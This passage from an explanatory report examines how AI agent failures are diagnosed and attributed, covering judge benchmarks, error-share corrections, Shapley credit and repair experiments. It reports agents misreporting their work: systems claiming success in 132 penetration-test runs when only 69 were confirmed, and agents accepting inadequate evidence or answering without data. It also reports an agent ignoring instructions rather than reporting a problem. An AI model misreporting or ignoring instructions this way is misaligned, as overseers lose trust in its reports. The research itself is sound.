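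The four judges fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels did much worse. All had scored at least 99.7% before the change, but the two with 1.5 billion parameters then lost 98 and 99 points, and the two with 8 billion lost 31 and 36. The word classifier, which can't detect where reasoning stops, lost only nine points with the same added text, so most of the fine-tuned judges' losses must come from their dependence on the cue. A developer could not have detected this dependence from their original scores.

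The other two tests matter most on AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes inserted errors with natural failures, which agents produced on their own.

| Method | Inserted errors (108) | Natural failures (55) | All (163) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, one step at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1, all steps so far | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |

GPT-4.1 and the classifier were each right on 82 runs, but both were right on only 36. GPT-4.1 was right on 46 of the 81 runs that the classifier got wrong, a residual accuracy of 56.8%.

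The tie depends entirely on the mix. If w is the share of inserted errors, the methods are equal when the classifier's lead on those errors cancels its deficit on natural failures:

17.6w = 34.5(1 − w), so w ≈ 0.66

Inserted errors make up 66.3% of this benchmark, but a company's real failures contain none, so GPT-4.1 would probably be the much better choice for labelling them. The kind of task may explain part of the reversal, because every coding failure in AFTraj is inserted and most of the natural failures come from tasks with tools.

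The scoring rule can also hide differences between methods. On Aegis, a benchmark where the task is to name all the faulty agents in a conversation, blaming every agent achieved an F1 of 49.2% and GPT-4.1 achieved 50.0%. When Xu and Gao counted only answers that named exactly the right agents, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

The audit also affects how to read DeFA's 76% to 80% step accuracy on Who&When Pro. Deng and colleagues did not fine-tune DeFA on the labels, so it probably doesn't depend on cues as the fine-tuned judges did. But inserted errors may be easier to recognise than real ones. The failures in Who&When arose naturally, so DeFA's 49% to 53% on that benchmark is a better guide to what a developer can expect, although the runs there also tend to be longer.

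### Correcting a reported share

A judge that makes mistakes on individual runs also distorts the totals. Suppose it catches 70% of perception errors and wrongly applies that label to 10% of other failures. If 100 of 1,000 failed runs are really perception errors, the expected result is:

| True cause | Judge chose "perception error" | Judge chose another label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception error | 70 | 30 | 100 |
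| Another cause | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

The judge reports a share of 16%, although the true share is 10%. To work backwards, let r be the reported share, s the share of perception errors that the judge catches, f its false-alarm rate and t the true share. Then

r = s × t + f × (1 − t), so t = (r − f) ÷ (s − f)

Here, t = (0.16 − 0.10) ÷ (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.10. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It corrects the total but not the individual labels. Only 70 of the 160 runs labelled "perception error" are labelled correctly, so a developer who opens one will more often find a different problem.

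The result is also sensitive to the false-alarm rate, f. If the company estimated the 10% from 100 hand-labelled runs, the real rate could be from about 6% to 17%. That uncertainty alone would allow a true share from zero to about 16%. For a rare cause, estimating the false-alarm rate precisely matters more than slightly improving the judge.

To correct all the categories together, the company measures how often the judge gives each label to runs with each true cause, then solves the resulting equations. If the judge labels knowledge and decision errors almost identically, the equations can't separate them, and the company should report the two as one group.

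### A routine for checking a judge

Before a company relies on a judge's labels, it can check them as follows:

1. **Label a sample by hand.** Draw failed runs at random and have people label them without seeing the judge's answers. Where people themselves disagree, the judge's score can't show much about its accuracy.
2. **Use natural failures.** Take the sample from the agent's own work. Inserted errors are useful for practice, but the judge's error rates on them may not apply to real failures.
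3. **Add runs for rare causes.** If 5% of failures involve manipulated input, 200 random runs will contain only about ten. Draw extra runs that the judge labelled as manipulated, then weight the results so that these runs don't count too heavily.
4. **Score the step and the cause separately.** Also give the judge the correct step and ask only for the cause. If it still chooses the wrong label, better searching won't help.
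5. **Compare it with simple rules.** Try always choosing the last step, always choosing the most common cause, and a classifier that counts words. A judge that can't beat these adds little.
6. **Report results for each category.** If 60% of failures are decision errors, a judge that always gives that answer is 60% accurate and never detects an attack. In the test of Continual Search on 50 long records, Opus 4.8's first answers caught only 5% of the faults in the benchmarks themselves. One further round of searching raised this to 50% without any false alarms.
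7. **Repeat the check after any change.** A new judge model, agent or codebook can alter the error rates, and a correction based on the old rates would then give the wrong shares.

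## Handling failures with more than one cause

Correcting a judge's totals works only if each failed run has one true cause, and many don't. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 failures from the Who&When benchmark and considered the labels uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had tried several plans in one run, and each plan could fail at a different point. In the other five, it was unclear which agent was responsible. For example, a coordinating agent told a browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked on an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. An investigator can still check for each of the four causes separately, but may not find exactly one.

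### How two causes can combine

Suppose the invoice agent misreads the total of £1,870 as £1,370 and also makes another error. The two errors can be related in three ways:

- **One produces the other.** Payments above £1,500 need a manager's approval. After deducting the £200 credit note from the misread total, the agent thinks it owes only £1,170, so it doesn't ask. The missing approval looks like a decision error, but the agent acted sensibly on what it had read.
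- **Each is sufficient.** The agent also pays into the merchant's old account, although it has read a genuine notice of the change. Either error alone would have made the payment wrong.
- **They matter only together.** The payment system warns that the total doesn't match the purchase order, and the agent ignores the warning. Reading the total correctly or acting on the warning would have prevented the wrong payment.

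| Relation between the errors | Correct only the misreading | Correct only the other error | Correct both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One produces the other | Success | Failure (approved, but the wrong amount) | Success |
| Each is sufficient | Failure | Failure | Success |
| They matter only together | Success | Success | Success |

Testing one repair at a time can mislead. If either error is enough to cause the failure, neither repair helps alone, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that neither error mattered. If the failure requires both errors, either repair prevents it, so each error can look like the only cause. The trace from a repaired run can also show whether one error produced the other. For example, suppose an agent misreads a total and fails to ask for approval. If it asks for approval once it has the right total, the missing approval was a consequence of the misreading.

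DoVer, a program by Ma and colleagues, edits a plan or an instruction at the suspected step and resumes the run. If the agents follow the edit and still fail, DoVer rejects the diagnosis. That would be a mistake if another cause, sufficient on its own to make the run fail, remained. DoVer reduces this risk by testing each plan within a run separately and measuring partial progress. On two sets of tasks, its edits turned 18% and 28% of failures into successes, but the tests confirmed or refuted only 30% to 60% of the diagnoses.

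### Dividing the credit between two repairs

Agents act partly by chance, so an investigator has to compare success rates. Suppose a company re-runs a failed task many times to test two repairs. The perception repair gives the agent the correct total as text, and the decision repair adds a reminder to act on warnings.

| Repair | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Perception only | 40% |
| Decision only | 20% |
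| Both | 80% |

If the company repairs perception first, that repair earns 30 points and the decision repair then earns 40. In the opposite order, the decision repair earns 10 and the perception repair 60. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages over all possible orders. With n possible repairs, let S be any set of repairs that leaves out repair i, and let v(S) be the success rate with the repairs in S. The share of repair i is

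φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every possible S. For the two repairs here, this gives

φ(perception) = ½ × (40 − 10) + ½ × (80 − 20) = 45

φ(decision) = ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (80 − 40) = 25

The shares add up to the total gain of 70 points. But they hide how much the repairs depend on each other. Here, 80 − 40 − 20 + 10 = 30 points appear only when the company makes both repairs, and the formula gives half of these to each. Agents with very different problems can have the same shares:

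| Agent | No repair | Perception only | Decision only | Both | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs reinforce each other | 10% | 40% | 20% | 80% | 45 and 25 |
| Repairs act independently | 10% | 55% | 35% | 80% | 45 and 25 |
| Repairs overlap | 10% | 70% | 50% | 80% | 45 and 25 |

If the company made only the perception repair, one of these agents would reach 40% and another 70%. The shares also depend on which orders count. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), which divides a financial agent's losses between its decisions and infrastructure faults, cites asymmetric Shapley values, a variant that gives some orders more weight than others. If only the order in which the agent works counted, with reading before deciding, perception's share would be 30 points and the decision's 40, which reverses the ranking.

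*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes using Shapley values to identify the agents responsible for a failure. *Causal Agent Replay* applies them to individual steps. It tests the calculation on a simulated run that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The correct shares of the failure were 0.455 for each of these steps and zero for a third. The program estimated 0.44, 0.45 and about zero, whereas testing one step at a time gave effects that added up to more than the total. The estimates were accurate in this simulation, but the researchers did not validate the method on real failures with known causes.

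The method also takes a lot of computation. A run with 40 steps has more than a trillion combinations of steps, so the program samples a limited number of orders. Four causes have only 16 combinations, but each combination needs many runs. With 30 runs for each of the four conditions in the invoice example, the 95% interval for the 30-point interaction would be about 1 to 59 points.

### Repairing a captioning system one part at a time

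This problem predates language-model agents. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studied a system that captioned images in three stages. A detector listed words for what was in the image, a language model wrote possible captions from those words alone, and a reranker chose the best caption. Paid online workers corrected the output of one component, the rest of the system continued from the corrected version, and workers rated the final captions for 1,000 images.

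| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points from correcting everything, so the repairs look almost independent on average, but they can interact on individual images. In one image, the detector had wrongly listed a computer among the objects. When workers corrected the list, the caption got worse, because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses and described a person instead. A repair that fails or does harm on its own may therefore still be needed as part of a larger one.

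In the experiment, improving the reranker helped more than improving the detector, the opposite of what the system's designers had expected. Part of the reranker's advantage probably comes from being the last component. Workers who choose the final caption can avoid mistakes made by both earlier components, much as a person who corrects the invoice agent's payment can make the run succeed whatever went wrong before.

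### Several root causes in failed penetration tests

The most detailed evidence on how often agent failures have more than one cause comes from penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. *From Assistant to Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three agent systems on 20 tasks, each based on a publicly known vulnerability. Each system attempted every task three times with GPT-4.1 and three times with GPT-5.1. The systems reported success in 132 of the 360 runs, but the researchers confirmed only 69. Two annotators then marked every root cause they found in the 291 failed runs, and a third expert helped settle disagreements.

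| Root cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Could not turn knowledge of the vulnerability into a working attack | 80.8% |
| Repeated something that had already failed in the same run | 66.7% |
| Assumed that a missing tool, file or other resource was available | 56.4% |
| Drifted away from the relevant line of attack | 56.0% |
| Accepted inadequate evidence of success | 49.8% |
| Linked the vulnerability to the wrong part of the target | 42.6% |
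| Used a suitable tool incorrectly | 39.9% |
| Repeated a mistake from an earlier run of the same task | 35.7% |
| Got partway but failed to obtain the required evidence | 7.9% |

The shares add up to 436%, so the average failed run had more than four of the nine causes. These nine don't match perception, knowledge, manipulation and decision errors one to one. One agent mistook a flaw in the monitoring program Zabbix for a flaw in a database tool, which is a knowledge error. Another retried a failed edit after an explicit message not to, which could be a perception or a decision error. The most common of the nine causes was also among those the annotators agreed on least in a calibration sample.

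Drifting and repeating occurred together in 122 runs, and 74.8% of the runs with drift also had repetition. But repetition was common everywhere, so the two causes would have occurred together in about 114 runs even if they had been unrelated within each combination of system and model. The overlap is therefore weaker evidence of a link than Yu and colleagues suggest. They call the link particularly strong and propose that agents often drift onto an unproductive path and then keep repeating failed actions there.

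A label also doesn't show that the cause affected the result. An agent may waste a few steps repeating a failed command in a run that would have failed anyway. Yu and colleagues did not fix the causes and re-run the agents, so their percentages measure how often each problem occurred, not how many failures it caused. They did add a single label for the phase of the attack where the main obstacle arose. If an agent chose the wrong entry point and its attacks then failed repeatedly, they recorded the choice of entry point. This keeps consequences out of the phase statistics, but it relies on the annotators' judgement of what blocked the run.

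### Does a diagnosis lead to the right repair?

A developer might accept an imperfect diagnosis if it leads to a working repair. Luan and colleagues tested this on 536 failed runs by three multi-agent systems. Their program checks for symptoms such as a broken task constraint or a repeated action. It restores the recorded run up to the first sufficiently suspicious step, adds an instruction listing the symptoms and the evidence, and lets the agents continue.

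| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures turned into successes |
|---|---|---|
| Resume from the last step with a generic reminder | 1 | 1.31% |
| Resume from a random step with a generic reminder | 1 | 3.73% |
| Start again with a critic's generic advice | 3 | 3.73% |
| Start again after reflecting on the failed answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Start again with no advice | 3 | 6.90% |
| Resume from the suspicious step with specific guidance | 1 | 20.15% |

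The diagnosed repair worked almost three times as often as rerunning the agent without advice, and used a third as many attempts. However, the reruns may have been an unusually weak comparison. Luan and colleagues recorded 1,021 API calls (requests to the model) for them, which is fewer than one per attempt, so either the log is incomplete or many attempts did very little work.

The comparison with a random step is closer, because both methods resume a recorded run once. But only the suspicious step came with specific guidance, so Luan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the gain came from choosing the step and how much from the guidance.

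A successful re-run doesn't prove that anything has been repaired. When 54 successful runs were repeated three times each, 85 of the 162 attempts failed. In one case, the agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, but the pages they retrieved lacked the data. One re-run passed with an answer of 30%, even though the original problem remained and the agents reported that they had relied on general weather patterns.

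Qi and colleagues report a 10.8-point gain when agents retried failed tasks with TrajDebug's diagnosis. The experiment compares the second attempt with the first and has no control in which agents retried without the diagnosis. Because the researchers re-ran only the failures, the success rate could not fall, and some tasks would probably have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. If a quarter of the failures would have, chance alone would account for about 5.5 points of the gain.

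A plain prompt that asked a model to find the faulty step and write advice gained 9.2 points, so TrajDebug beat it by only 1.6 points. In a stricter comparison, Qi and colleagues used the same program to write both sets of hints and changed only the step it was given. With TrajDebug's step, the average success rate was about 2.2 points higher, or six more tasks out of 264. This is the best evidence in the study that locating the faulty step more accurately helps, but a difference of six tasks could easily be due to chance.

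Another experiment avoids the bias of re-running only failures. The agent received diagnoses from a third of the tasks as general advice on the rest, where its success rate could rise or fall. TrajDebug's advice raised the success rate by 5.7 points on average. Advice from the plain prompt barely changed the average and made results worse on airline tasks. The gain from TrajDebug is again only about ten tasks, but it suggests that some diagnoses help beyond the run that produced them.

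To credit a diagnosis, a researcher would need to give the same failed runs the same number of attempts under four conditions:

| Condition | What the difference from the previous condition measures |
|---|---|
| Run again unchanged | – |
| Add a neutral reminder to check the work | The effect of any extra prompt |
| Add an equally detailed but wrong diagnosis | The effect of detailed advice |
| Add the actual diagnosis | The effect of the diagnosis being right |

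The success rate in the unchanged runs shows how much luck contributes. A wrong diagnosis may do harm, which would exaggerate the actual diagnosis's advantage over it, so the actual diagnosis should also beat the neutral reminder. The wrong diagnosis should name the right step but the wrong cause, such as a misreading when the agent actually ignored a warning, so that the comparison tests the cause and not just the location. Neither Luan and colleagues nor Qi and colleagues tried this, so their gains don't show that naming the right cause matters.

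### Real causes or pointers to a repair?

One view is that the categories describe separate faults that exist whether or not anyone can repair them. Several experiments support this by isolating one fault at a time. The Perception-Fusion Gap counts errors on text that a model can read, and the belief-action gap separates poor use of information from a lack of it. If the faults are real, a diagnosis from one task should help predict failures on others. For instance, an agent that misreads faint digits on invoices should also misread them on delivery notes.

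The other view is that a category only needs to point to a useful repair. Luan and colleagues call their four categories "operational symptoms rather than mutually exclusive causal mechanisms", and their annotators assigned each run an average of 2.77 of them. Ma and colleagues likewise judge a diagnosis by whether the resulting edit brings the task closer to success. This approach avoids arguments about which of several causes is the true one and suits a developer who has to choose what to change next.

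But a successful repair is a poor guide to the cause if it works for many causes. A payment tool that blocks any amount that differs from the verified total would stop payments based on a misreading, a missing rule or a bad choice. It would be a good safeguard, but developers could not tell from its success which error the agent had made. Classifying failures by what repairs them would also make the categories depend on the tools available. A developer who could not retrain the model might merge two causes that a better-equipped developer would keep apart.

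Both views imply the same prediction, which researchers could test by applying both the perception repair (sharper scans) and the decision repair (reminders about warnings) to runs with either label. If the labels identify separate causes, sharper scans should fix many runs labelled "perception error" and few labelled "decision error", and reminders should do the reverse. If both repairs help both groups equally, the distinction has little practical value for that agent, even if annotators agree on the labels.

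### One label, several labels or shares

Which format to use depends on what the reader will do with the results. The table uses the run in which the agent misread the total and ignored the warning, with the repair rates from the earlier example.

| Format | Example | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | Perception error | Counting failures so that the shares add up to 100% | Hides the ignored warning |
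| Several labels | Perception error and decision error | Finding causes that often occur together | Does not show which ones mattered |
| Graded shares | Perception 45 points, decision 25 points | Comparing repairs after many re-runs | Hides whether the repairs depend on each other |

Graded results can also come from annotators' votes, as in the ranking of steps by In and colleagues. Voting takes far fewer resources than re-running an agent, but it measures agreement among annotators rather than effect on the outcome, so a report should state whether a share comes from votes or from repairs.

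For routine failures, the sample codebook's primary label and list of contributing causes are probably enough. When a failure is serious enough to justify many re-runs, the company should publish the success rates for no repair, each repair alone and both together. Readers can calculate the Shapley shares from these four rates, but not the reverse.
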